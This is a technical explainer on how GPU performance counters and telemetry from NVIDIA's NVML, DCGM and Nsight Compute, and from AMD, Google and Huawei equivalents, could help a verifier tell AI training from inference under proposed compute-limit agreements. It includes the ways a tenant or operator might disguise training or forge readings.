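# GPU performance counters and memory telemetry as evidence of AI training

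## What an accelerator does during training and what a verifier wants to know

A performance counter is a register inside a processor that counts events, such as clock cycles in which a unit was busy or bytes that crossed a link. Chip makers include counters so that engineers can find out why a program runs slowly, and data-centre companies collect the readings over time, as telemetry, to maintain their machines. Several proposals for regulating advanced AI would limit how much computation anyone may use to train new models but leave people free to run existing ones. Both activities use the same chips, often in the same building, so an outsider enforcing such a limit needs a way to tell them apart. In the last few years, researchers in AI governance have become interested in counter readings as one possible way to do this.

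A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by running text through the model and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a request.

### The parts of the chip

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying matrices, and an AI accelerator is a chip that does many multiplications at once. Nearly all the published experiments on counters use NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The H100, for example, has 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs) (NVIDIA, 2022). Each SM has 128 general-purpose arithmetic cores and four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the products in hardware. The tensor cores do most of the computation in AI. At 16-bit precision they peak at 1,000 trillion operations a second, against 120 trillion for the general-purpose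 cores. Someone who trained a model on the general-purpose cores alone, to keep the counter for tensor-core activity low, would therefore run at about an eighth of the speed.

Device memory consists of stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor in the same package. It holds the weights and any intermediate results the program needs. The H100 has 80 GB of device memory but only 50 MB of shared cache on the processor itself, so a large model's weights have to cross the memory interface repeatedly. Outside the package, NVLink connects the GPU to other GPUs nearby, and PCIe connects it to the host, an ordinary computer. In most servers, PCIe also connects the GPU to the network cards through which it reaches GPUs elsewhere. The host launches the GPU's work as a sequence of kernels, each a single program such as one matrix multiplication.

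NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, Rubin, has the same parts at higher speeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
| PCIe bandwidth | 128 GB/s | up to 256 GB/s |

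Memory is about 23 times faster than PCIe on the H100 and about 86 times faster on Rubin. Programmers therefore send as little as they can over the links, so heavy traffic between GPUs usually means that the job needs it.

### One step of training

A large training run takes thousands or millions of steps over weeks or months. Each step has four phases.

In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of text, split into short pieces called tokens, through the layers of the model. The main operation in each layer multiplies an input matrix X by a weight matrix W to give an output Y = XW. The tensor cores are busy most of the time because each weight loaded from memory is used for every token in the batch. Device memory fills up with the layers' intermediate results, called activations, which the next phase needs. At the end, the program computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the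 model's predictions were from the actual text.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the program needs two more products, XᵀG for the weights and GWᵀ for the input, and it passes GWᵀ to the preceding layer. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and the two together take about three times what inference would need for the same text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on concealment, since the extra arithmetic uses energy however the software is disguised. The limit holds for a given number of tokens, so a verifier who does not know how many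 tokens a chip processed cannot apply it directly. Inference on three times as many tokens takes about the same arithmetic as the training.

The GPUs then exchange gradients. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU has processed different text, so they must average their gradients before updating the weights, an operation called an all-reduce. It loads NVLink and the network and leaves the tensor cores mostly idle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds during communication. A job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the compute-heavy part typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

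This rhythm is the best-known mark of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models it as alternating high and low phases, with a frequency that is fixed within a run but differs between runs. This is a simplification, because GPUs that share a large model also communicate during the forward and backward passes. Operators also have legitimate reasons to flatten the power swings, which can destabilise the electricity grid. The power supply in *EasyRider* flattens them at the rack level.

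In the last phase, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the model's weights. It reads both from device memory, does simple arithmetic on each number separately, and writes the results back. Memory is busy during this short phase, while the tensor cores are nearly idle. This is the only one of the four phases that rewrites the weights, which inference never has to do.

### Inference

Language model inference has two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, computes two sets of numbers called the key and the value. The program stores these in device memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

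Prefill and decode load the chip very differently. Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, as training does. Decode multiplies a matrix by something close to a single vector, so the GPU has to fetch all the weights and the cache for a small amount of arithmetic. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on A100s, the generation before the H100, running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For one representative matrix multiplication, tensor cores were up to 93% busy and device memory up to 19% busy in prefill, compared with at most 36% and 64% in decode.

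Power separates the two phases much less well. Park and colleagues found it roughly stable from prefill to decode. *AIMeter* (2025), with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an A800, reports prefill peaks nearly 90 W above those of decode. The two results may well be compatible, since the models and chips differ and peak power is not the same as typical power. A verifier with only a power reading has less evidence than one who also has the tensor-core and memory figures.

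Serving many users at once makes decode look more like prefill, because the vectors of different users stack into a matrix. Memory limits the batch size. The KV cache holds 2 × (tokens per request) × (layers) × (key-value heads) × (numbers per head) × (requests in the batch) numbers. For the same Llama model, with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, this is 163,840 numbers per token, or about 0.33 MB at 16-bit precision. A batch of 32 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would need about 1 TB, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s.

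Prefill is hard for a verifier to distinguish from training because its arithmetic is essentially that of the forward pass. Many services now run prefill and decode on separate servers, so some GPUs do only prefill, and their tensor cores can be as busy as those of a GPU in training. High tensor-core activity alone is therefore weak evidence of training. The backward pass, the exchange of gradients and the updating of weights are better evidence, because inference has none of them. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training, the model first generates many answers by ordinary inference, and a training step on those answers follows.

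### Ratios, totals and sensors

People use the word "counter" loosely for readings of quite different kinds, and the differences affect what each can prove.

A busy-time ratio is the share of clock cycles in an interval during which a unit was active. A register counts the busy cycles, and software divides that count by the total cycles in the interval. The tensor-core and memory percentages above are ratios of this kind. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that such a value is an average over the interval. A reading of 50% over one second could come from steady half-use or from half a second at full speed followed by half a second of waiting, and a training step shorter than a second may not be visible in the reading. The ratio also measures time and is a poor guide to how much work was done. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a list of the fields its monitoring software can export, counts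 an SM as active in any cycle in which it holds at least one warp, a group of 32 threads, even though it has room for many more.

A running total, such as errors corrected or bytes sent over a link, only goes up. The monitor takes two readings and subtracts. If nothing resets the register in between, the difference includes everything that happened between the readings, however far apart they are. NVIDIA's list uses "counter" only for totals and calls the ratios "gauges", although the ratios also come from hardware performance counters.

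Power and temperature readings come from physical sensors rather than counters. A power reading covers everything the chip is doing, so it cannot show which unit drew the current. However, a probe on a cable outside the chip can also measure power, though not the tensor cores' busy cycles. This second measurement matters a good deal when the verifier does not trust the chip's owner.

### The verifier's question

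*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the problem in the form later work adopted. A Prover, who develops AI systems, wants to show a Verifier that it has followed agreed rules on large training runs. The Verifier may be a government overseeing its own companies, or one state checking another. Shavit's precedent was nuclear inspection, since the same types of centrifuge make uranium for reactors and for bombs, and inspectors have had to establish which since 1970. In his scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level program that runs on the chip, would occasionally save a copy of the weights in device memory, and the owner would keep records showing which training run had produced them. Inspectors could then check the kind of training and its scale without using activity counters.

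*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. No such treaty is in force. The draft measures training in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations on numbers. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Some models that existed when the paper was written had already exceeded the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

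Chips in those facilities could keep running existing AI services, so monitoring starts with determining whether a chip is doing inference or training. If the inspecting body cannot get enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Without a good test, the agreement would either let forbidden training through or shut down services it was meant to allow. Scher and colleagues concede that the distinction would not be enough if existing models could do dangerous research themselves, since that research would be inference. In August 2025 they judged that models were not obviously capable of this. As models take over more of the work of AI research, that judgement weakens and a test for training covers less of the danger.

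### The tenant and the operator

Rahman and Tajdari define the two kinds of cheater that come up in this literature. One is a tenant who rents GPU time from a cloud company and tries to pass off training as something else. The tenant controls the software inside the rented machine, while the cloud company controls the hardware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among customers), and can read the counters itself. The tenant can therefore only change the workload until accurate readings look innocent, for example by mixing training with real inference, and this slows the training down. The tenant might also split a run among several cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold, which can be detected only if each company can recognise training on its own machines. The cloud company is in a weaker position to monitor customers who rent "bare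 metal" and run all the software on the server. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as go-betweens for regulators, notes that utilization data are hard to collect in that case.

The operator owns or runs the machines and is trying to deceive an outside regulator or another state. It can disguise the workload in every way a tenant can, and can also falsify the report. A counter value passes from the register through the chip's firmware, the driver and a monitoring program before it reaches the verifier. The operator controls the driver and the monitoring program, and in the hard case the firmware as well. With that much control, the operator doesn't need disguises that slow the training down. It can record the counters during an afternoon of real inference and send those values instead.

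Researchers have dealt with the operator's control over telemetry in different ways. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that stops anyone from switching off the readings or feeding in false ones, and their results depend on it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that remain when neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checks the operator's declared work with a current sensor outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also uses a probe on the power supply, and identifies the operator's control over the software that reads the counters as the main weakness of on-chip telemetry.

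The operator is the most important case for an international agreement. Many AI developers run their own data centres, as *Governing Through the Cloud* points out, so no independent cloud company stands between them and the regulator. Between states, the operator may be the government that signed the treaty, with its engineers and intelligence services. Shavit limits this opponent by treating the Prover as a "covert adversary", who will break the rule only while still able to appear compliant. Such an operator will not openly refuse to hand over readings, because a refusal would be grounds for suspicion. The verifier therefore has to plan for an operator who hands over everything requested, with some of it forged.

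## The always-on counters and how a reading is produced

Most readings an operator could give a verifier come from software it already runs to maintain its machines. On NVIDIA hardware, this is mainly the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) and the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). NVML comes with the driver, the program through which the host's operating system controls the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, it also supplies the figures in `nvidia-smi`, the command engineers type to look at a GPU. DCGM works at a higher level and monitors every GPU in a server on a schedule. Both add little enough overhead to leave running all the time. NVIDIA's developer profiler, Nsight Compute, reads far more counters but slows programs down too much to run continuously.

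### From the register to the dashboard

A reading of how busy an H100's tensor cores were during a particular second starts with two registers on the chip. One goes up in each clock cycle in which an SM's tensor cores are working, and the other counts all the cycles that pass. Neither register holds anything about the program, the numbers it multiplied or the customer who launched it, so an operator reveals little about its models by sharing these readings with a verifier.

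Firmware on the chip gathers the register values into a sample, which the driver carries to the host. GPM is the part of NVML that reads these counters, and it works on the H100's generation, called Hopper, and later ones. In *GPM Functions*, NVIDIA tells programmers to leave more than 100 milliseconds between samples because the chip refreshes them no faster than that. Since version 418.43, the Linux driver has let only administrators read the profiling counters.

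NVML calculates a percentage from the difference between two samples. If the clock ticked 1.7 billion times between the samples and the tensor cores were busy for 1.36 billion of those ticks, the reading is 1.36 / 1.7 = 80%. Ordinary software on the host's processor does this arithmetic, so the GPU itself never produces the 80% that a verifier would see.

DCGM adds scheduling and storage. Its background program, the host engine, accepts requests called watches, which specify the GPUs, the fields to collect, the interval and how long to keep the results. The engine timestamps each sample when it collects it. According to NVIDIA's *Learn*, an introduction to DCGM, reading a field normally returns a stored sample and doesn't query the hardware again, so the timestamp may be earlier than the time of reading. The samples are held in the host's memory and, as NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* explains,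 disappear when the engine stops, so an operator who wants a lasting record has to copy them elsewhere.

In many data centres, a program called DCGM Exporter publishes the latest counter values in the format used by Prometheus, an open-source database for measurements over time, and a dashboard graphs them. The exporter labels each value with details such as the GPU's unique identifier and, if the operator has set this up, the name of the job that was using the GPU. The job name comes from the host's scheduling software, and the chip cannot confirm it.

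Some dashboards also interpret the numbers. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes one for a research cluster that classifies a GPU's activity as input and output when PCIe traffic reaches 1 GB/s. A verifier would do better to ask for the stored values, since a rule written to help engineers find slow jobs may hide the differences that matter for detecting training.

The exported values can also be incomplete because of how the tool is configured. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* shows that the standard configuration includes tensor-core and memory activity, but the operator has to enable SM activity, the separate number types and the running totals by hand. In NVIDIA's Run:ai, a system for sharing GPUs among teams, an administrator also has to enable the profiling metrics. A treaty would have to specify the configuration as well as the tool. An operator who controls the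 host can also change the values at any step after they leave the chip. DCGM itself can inject synthetic values so that engineers can test their alarms.

### What NVML reports

NVML's basic readings are the ones most people see. DCGM republishes them under its own field numbers. NVIDIA recently renamed many of these fields but kept the numbers, so older papers and newer documentation often use different names for the same field. The current names come from NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*. The names below omit the shared prefix `DCGM_FI_`.

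| Reading | Field | Older name | Current name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 203 | `DEV_GPU_UTIL` | `DEV_GPU_UTIL_RATIO` |
| Memory utilization | 204 | `DEV_MEM_COPY_UTIL` | unchanged |
| Memory used | 252 | `DEV_FB_USED` | unchanged |
| Power, watts | 155 | `DEV_POWER_USAGE` | `DEV_BOARD_POWER_WATTS` |
| Energy since the driver last loaded | 156 | `DEV_TOTAL_ENERGY_CONSUMPTION` | unchanged |
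| Chip temperature | 150 | `DEV_GPU_TEMP` | `DEV_GPU_TEMP_CELSIUS` |
| SM clock and memory clock | 100, 101 | `DEV_SM_CLOCK`, `DEV_MEM_CLOCK` | unchanged |
| PCIe traffic (deprecated) | 200, 201 | `DEV_PCIE_TX_THROUGHPUT`, `DEV_PCIE_RX_THROUGHPUT` | unchanged |

GPU utilization is the figure people misread most often. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. Utilization doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel used. A trivial kernel running continuously on one of the H100's 132 SMs produces a reading of 100%, even though the other 131 are idle. A reading of 100% can therefore come from training, inference, or almost no work at all.

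Memory utilization has the same weakness. It is the percentage of time in which the program was reading or writing device memory, so it measures neither how full the memory was nor how many bytes moved. Memory used measures how full it was, but programs often reserve memory long before they need it. Inference servers commonly reserve most of the device memory for the KV cache at start-up, so the reading is just as high with no users as with thousands.

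Sensors measure the chip's power draw, but on the A100 and H100 the reading that `nvidia-smi` shows covers only about a quarter of the running time. Changes in power during the rest of the time don't affect the reading, so it can miss the rhythm of training steps. Temperature changes much more slowly than the work that causes it, so it shows that a chip has been busy but little about the pattern of that work.

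The clock readings give the current frequencies of the SMs and the memory. They are of little interest alone, but the percentages DCGM reports depend on them. NVML's older PCIe reading counts bytes over a window of about 20 milliseconds, so polling it once a second captures about 2% of the traffic. NVIDIA now directs users to DCGM fields 1009 and 1010 instead.

### What DCGM adds

DCGM's profiling fields come from hardware counters inside the SMs and at the edges of the chip. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines them in full under their older names.

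| Field | Older name | Current name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | `PROF_GR_ENGINE_ACTIVE` | `PROF_GR_ENGINE_UTIL_RATIO` | Share of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engine was busy |
| 1002 | `PROF_SM_ACTIVE` | `PROF_SM_UTIL_RATIO` | Share of time in which an SM held at least one warp, averaged over all SMs |
| 1003 | `PROF_SM_OCCUPANCY` | `PROF_SM_OCCUPANCY_RATIO` | Warps present, as a share of the most the SMs can hold |
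| 1004 | `PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE` | `PROF_TENSOR_UTIL_RATIO` | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were busy |
| 1005 | `PROF_DRAM_ACTIVE` | `PROF_DRAM_UTIL_RATIO` | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from device memory |
| 1006, 1007, 1008 | `PROF_PIPE_FP64_ACTIVE`, and the same for FP32 and FP16 | `PROF_FP64_UTIL_RATIO`, and the same for FP32 and FP16 | Share of cycles in which the general-purpose units for 64-, 32- or 16-bit numbers were busy |
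| 1009, 1010 | `PROF_PCIE_TX_BYTES`, `PROF_PCIE_RX_BYTES` | unchanged | Bytes per second sent and received over PCIe |
| 1011, 1012 | `PROF_NVLINK_TX_BYTES`, `PROF_NVLINK_RX_BYTES` | unchanged | Bytes per second sent and received over NVLink |
| 1013, 1014, 1015 | `PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_IMMA_ACTIVE`, and the same for HMMA and DFMA | `PROF_IMMA_UTIL_RATIO`, and the same for HMMA and DFMA | Tensor-core activity on integers, half-precision and double-precision numbers |

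**SM active** is a better guide than GPU utilization because it falls when a kernel uses only part of the chip. For the trivial kernel in the example, it would be below 1%. But a warp waiting for data from memory still counts as active, so the reading can be high while the SMs do little arithmetic. This is likely during decode, which has heavy memory traffic. **SM occupancy** measures how many warps the SMs are holding. NVIDIA cautions that higher occupancy does not necessarily mean better use of the GPU, and for the verifier's question it is mostly supporting evidence.

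**Tensor active**, the most important field for recognising AI work, counts busy cycles rather than operations. NVIDIA states that 100% corresponds to one tensor instruction every two cycles on every SM. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs were fully busy for the whole interval, that all of them were busy for a fifth of it, or something in between. Comparing it with SM active helps to separate these cases. The number of operations per busy cycle depends on the number format. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so two chips with the same tensor-active reading can differ by a factor of two in FLOP.

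Separate fields for tensor-core activity by number type help distinguish training from inference. NVIDIA abbreviates half-precision matrix multiplication as HMMA and integer matrix multiplication as IMMA. Most language-model training uses floating-point numbers, while some operators compress finished models to 8-bit integers to serve them more cheaply. High integer activity therefore suggests inference. Low integer activity is much weaker evidence of training, because a great deal of inference also uses floating-point numbers.

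The **FP16** field covers only the general-purpose units and excludes matrix work on the tensor cores, so it can read near zero on a chip training a large model at 16-bit precision. NVIDIA defines the FP32 field as covering integer operations as well as 32-bit floating-point ones. A newer field, 1016, reports integer activity separately.

**DRAM active** adds reads and writes together, so decode, which mostly reads, and the optimizer, which also writes, can produce the same percentage. Only a profiler that counts reads and writes separately can tell them apart. Multiplying DRAM active by the GPU's maximum bandwidth gives approximate traffic, so 40% on an H100 with 3 TB/s of bandwidth is about 1.2 TB/s. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* defines NVML's equivalent directly as a percentage of maximum bandwidth.

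The **PCIe and NVLink** fields have "bytes" in their names but report average rates over the interval, so subtracting one reading from the next, as one would with a running total, gives a meaningless result. NVIDIA's *Profiling* says the NVLink figure excludes protocol headers (the addressing information sent with the data), but its *Field Identifiers* says the figure includes them. The difference is unlikely to hide an exchange of gradients, but it would matter to a verifier checking that the bytes sent by one GPU match the bytes received by another.

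### The running totals

Fields 1084 to 1096 hold cumulative counts, and their names are the same in the older and newer documentation. They cover these quantities:

- all SM clock cycles elapsed (1084), and the cycles in which an SM was active (1085)
- cycles of tensor-core activity of any type (1086), then separately for the types that NVIDIA labels DMMA, HMMA, IMMA and DFMA (1087 to 1090)
- bytes sent and received over PCIe (1091 and 1092)
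- busy cycles of the integer, FP64, FP32 and FP16 units (1093 to 1096).

These running totals are more useful for verification than the percentages, because subtracting one reading from the next gives the full count of busy cycles even if monitoring was interrupted. NVML describes them as totals since reboot, so a restart resets them, and the inspector would need a reliable record of restarts. The energy total resets whenever the driver reloads.

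This group has no field for device memory. A verifier with only these totals could learn how long the tensor cores had been busy but not how much data had moved through memory, and so could not use the contrast between tensor and memory activity to distinguish decode from prefill and training. DCGM's cumulative NVLink byte counts (fields 1201 and 1203) exist only for fifth-generation NVLink and later, which excludes the H100. NVML lists NVLink totals separately for each link.

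Software seems to have gained access to the totals only recently. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, January 2026), a study at RWTH Aachen University, noted that software could not read NVML's underlying counts directly, only the finished percentages. NVIDIA's current list includes the counts.

### How clock speed distorts the percentages

In tests on H100s, the same study found that SM utilization often exceeded GPU utilization. The researchers had not expected this, since an SM can only be busy while a kernel is running. It happens because GPU utilization is a share of time, SM utilization is a share of clock cycles, and an idle GPU slows its clock.

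Suppose a kernel keeps every SM busy for half a second at 1,980 MHz, and the chip then idles for half a second at 345 MHz. The busy half contains 990 million cycles and the idle half about 173 million. SM utilization is the busy cycles divided by the total, 990 / 1,163, or 85%, although the chip worked for only half the time. The tensor-core percentage appeared to behave the same way.

The researchers then compared NVML's raw percentages with Nsight Compute's on a chemistry program, a linear-algebra benchmark and a suite of scientific benchmarks. On average, raw SM utilization differed from the profiler's figure by 28 percentage points and raw occupancy by 9 points. Correcting for clock speed and for the time when no kernel was running reduced the differences to about 2 points and 1 point. The programs were not AI workloads, and the error should be smaller for a training run that keeps the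 chip busy without long pauses. Inference with irregular demand is more prone to error because its chips idle between requests, so an uncorrected percentage makes them look busier and more like training than they were. A verifier can make the correction with the clock readings or the total of elapsed cycles.

With that caveat, the counters are better than the basic utilization figure. Over four weeks on 208 H100s, Wassermann and colleagues found that a GPU's power had a correlation of 0.79 with the GPU utilization that `nvidia-smi` reports and 0.95 with SM utilization.

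### Practical ceilings

Neither of the two most informative percentages reaches 100% in practice. NVIDIA puts the practical maximum for DRAM active at about 80%. Park and colleagues reported readings of up to 64% during decode on A100s. If they measured it in the same way, that peak was about four fifths of what the memory could deliver.

NVIDIA's documentation demonstrates the tensor active counter with a test program that does only half-precision matrix multiplication. The program held an A100 at about 93% tensor active while performing about 253 trillion operations a second, which is 81% of the chip's rated 312 trillion. The two percentages probably differ because the chip was running below its top clock speed. The counter measures busy cycles as a share of elapsed cycles, so a slower clock reduces the work done per second without reducing the percentage.

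The ceiling also depends on how the operator has configured the chip. Operators can divide an NVIDIA GPU into isolated partitions for different users. In another demonstration, an A100 split into two partitions ran the same test. Each partition showed about 95%, but the whole chip showed 82% because the partitions used only 84 of its 98 SMs. A verifier who compared this chip with an undivided one would wrongly conclude that it had spare capacity.

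### Intervals, groups and overhead

DCGM collects the profiling fields once a second by default and can collect them as often as every 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, an older guide, says DCGM is not designed for very fast sampling because collecting and processing the counter values takes time. Since the counters run continuously, a long interval captures all activity but blurs changes within it. To follow a repeating pattern at its true frequency, a monitor needs more than two readings per cycle. It can therefore follow training steps longer than two seconds at one reading a second, and steps longer than 0.2 seconds at the 100-millisecond limit.

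Readings can also lag behind the activity they measure. When Wassermann and colleagues polled `nvidia-smi` for counter values every 90 seconds, the traffic from a short job appeared one interval late. A verifier matching readings across several GPUs, or matching a GPU's readings with those of an external power meter, would need to allow for such delays.

Older chips cannot collect every field at once. NVIDIA's example is the T4, a small inference GPU from 2018, on which the fields fall into groups:

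| Group on the T4 | Fields |
|---|---|
| A.1 | SM active, SM occupancy, tensor active, FP32 |
| A.2 | FP64 |
| A.3 | FP16 |
| B | DRAM active |
| C | PCIe |
| D | Graphics engine |
| E | NVLink |

The T4 can collect all the fields in metric group A.1 together, along with those in B, C, D and E, but not with those in A.2 or A.3. On the V100, even SM active and tensor active can't be collected together. If a user requests incompatible fields, DCGM alternates between them and estimates each from the periods when it was measured. At short sampling intervals, some fields then return zero. These zeros look the same as readings from an idle chip, so a verifier should request fields that the chip can collect together.

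Profilers cause another kind of gap. On many GPUs, only one program can use the counter hardware at a time, so Nsight Compute and DCGM conflict. NVIDIA advises pausing DCGM, running the profiler and then resuming. The pause affects every GPU that the host engine manages, and DCGM returns blanks until it ends. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* gives customers similar instructions for chips including the T4, A10 and L20. Because honest operators will have some blank periods on such hardware, a dishonest operator can claim that its own were for profiling. That excuse may be weaker on newer hardware, since Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between NVML's counter readings and other profiling tools on the H100.

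NVIDIA describes the overhead for running programs as low. The load on the host grows with the number of fields and GPUs, the sampling rate, and how long DCGM keeps the samples. The amount of data is manageable, since ten eight-byte fields collected once a second come to about 7 MB per GPU per day, or about 0.7 TB a day for 100,000 GPUs before compression.

### AMD, Google and Huawei chips

Nothing in this scheme is unique to NVIDIA, but other makers expose fewer metrics or define them differently. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the manual for Omnia, an open-source toolkit that sets up computing clusters, lists compute-unit utilization and memory-controller utilization for AMD's data-centre GPUs. A compute unit corresponds roughly to an SM. AMD's closest counterpart to tensor active is `GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY`, but AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks it as deprecated and supported on no platform.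 The same list describes the PCIe receive and transmit fields as upcoming. AMD's profiling tools can measure matrix work in more detail, so the hardware does count it, but AMD has no simple standing metric for it that every operator would already be collecting.

Google's TPUs are AI accelerators that Google designs and mostly runs in its own data centres. For customers who rent them through its Kubernetes service, Google publishes duty cycle, memory use, memory-bandwidth utilization and "TensorCore utilization". TensorCore utilization has a stronger definition than NVIDIA's field 1004, because it divides the operations performed by the number the chip could have performed. The name is misleading for readers used to NVIDIA's terms, because a TPU's TensorCore is a whole processing block that includes a vector arithmetic unit as well as the matrix-multiplication units. The figure therefore does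 not isolate matrix multiplication. Google averages these metrics over about a minute, which hides individual training steps. Google's own engineers can presumably see much more, but a verifier would have to rely on what Google reports, since Google is the operator.

Huawei's Ascend chips matter to any agreement that includes China. The command `npu-smi`, Huawei's counterpart to `nvidia-smi`, reports power, temperature, memory use, memory-bandwidth use and the usage rate of the "AI Cores". On the original Ascend 910, each AI Core contained a matrix unit, a vector unit and a scalar unit, so the usage rate was closer to SM active than to tensor active. Later Ascend chips put the matrix and vector units in separate cores, which should make the rate more informative about matrix work. Engineers get a breakdown by type of unit from Huawei's profiler, which they run on a particular job rather than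 continuously across a data centre.

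## Read and write traffic measured kernel by kernel

Nsight Compute can measure DRAM reads and writes separately, which DCGM's DRAM active field does not. It also measures each kernel individually, whereas a DCGM reading covers at least a tenth of a second, in which a GPU may run thousands of kernels. Nsight Compute is slow, so it suits occasional tests better than continuous monitoring.

### What Nsight Compute records

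When an engineer starts a program through Nsight Compute, the tool loads its measurement libraries into the program's process. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, these libraries intercept the program's communication with the driver and collect the requested metrics whenever a kernel starts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the later steps in detail in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*. Each SM, shared-cache slice and device-memory channel has its own counters, which the tool can set to record any of a long list of events. The paper's catalogue for the H100 lists 2,785 events and about 236,000 metrics that NVIDIA's software can compute from them. A closed-source NVIDIA library determines which events a metric needs, and the driver sets the counters to match. After the kernel runs, the chip copies the counts into a buffer in the host's memory, and the library adds or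 averages them across the chip.

Four kinds of metric matter most to a verifier:

- the number of instructions the kernel executed, by type
- the bytes its SMs loaded and stored
- the bytes it read from device memory and, separately, the bytes it wrote there
- the shape of the launch, meaning how many blocks of threads the host started.

Bytes loaded by the SMs and bytes read from device memory can differ because the shared cache supplies some of the data. The tool's coverage also has gaps. In *How do I get the number of shared memory bytes loaded/stored*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user listed byte counters for device-memory reads and writes but found only instruction counts for the scratch memory inside each SM.

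NVIDIA's tools report only chip-wide figures, but Wang and colleagues found that the buffer holds a separate value for every unit, and they built a profiler that reads those values. Using it on an H100 restricted to 64 SMs, they found that one matrix multiplication kept 50 SMs busy 1.8 times as long as the other 14. Patterns like this might help a verifier recognise particular kernels, although Wang and colleagues built the profiler to predict performance.

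Kernel-level counts reveal more about a model than DCGM's percentages do. The counts contain no weights or text, but they depend directly on the sizes of the model's matrices and its number of layers, which some developers keep secret.

### Why the measurements are slow

Each unit can count only a few events at a time, so collecting many metrics takes several passes. Nsight Compute normally reruns the same kernel for each pass, a method NVIDIA calls kernel replay. Since a kernel usually overwrites some of its data, the tool first saves all the GPU memory the kernel can access. After the first pass, it checks which data changed and restores that data before each later pass. It also runs profiled kernels one at a time, so that each count belongs to a single kernel, and by default it empties the caches between them. This slows the program, which can no longer overlap kernels or, by default,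 reuse data cached by earlier ones.

The saved copy stays in device memory if there is room. Otherwise, as on a server whose KV cache fills the memory, it goes to the host over PCIe. Copying 60 GB from an H100 to its host would take about a second at the 64 GB/s that PCIe carries in one direction, while a decode kernel that reads a 34 MB matrix at 3 TB/s takes about 11 microseconds. This example is close to the worst case. The tool skips saving and restoring when the requested metrics fit into one pass, so a verifier who needs only a few counts can get them with much less overhead than one who asks for everything.

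Kernel replay doesn't work for every kernel. NVIDIA warns that a kernel that needs replies from the host while it runs typically hangs during replay, because the host replies only during the first pass. Gradient exchange, which a verifier would especially like to see, is likely to cause similar problems, because one GPU would repeat a transfer after the others had moved on.

NVIDIA's other modes have their own drawbacks. Application replay runs the whole program once for every pass, which works only if the program launches the same kernels each time. A service answering live requests doesn't launch the same kernels each time, and repeating a training run of several weeks would be too expensive. Range replay records a stretch of the program and repeats it without forcing the kernels to run one at a time, but it produces a single set of counts for the whole stretch.

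A verifier could also profile only some of the kernels. According to a reply in *Why does NCU perform global serialized execution for all current kernels*, a thread on the same forum, the tool should not serialize kernels it is not profiling, though it does some work at every launch. If profiling makes a kernel take 50 times as long, profiling one kernel in a thousand slows the program by about 5%, plus the time added at each launch. The selection would have to be unpredictable, and even then a cheating program could detect the measurement libraries, which run inside its own process, or detect that its kernels had slowed, and switch to innocent work.

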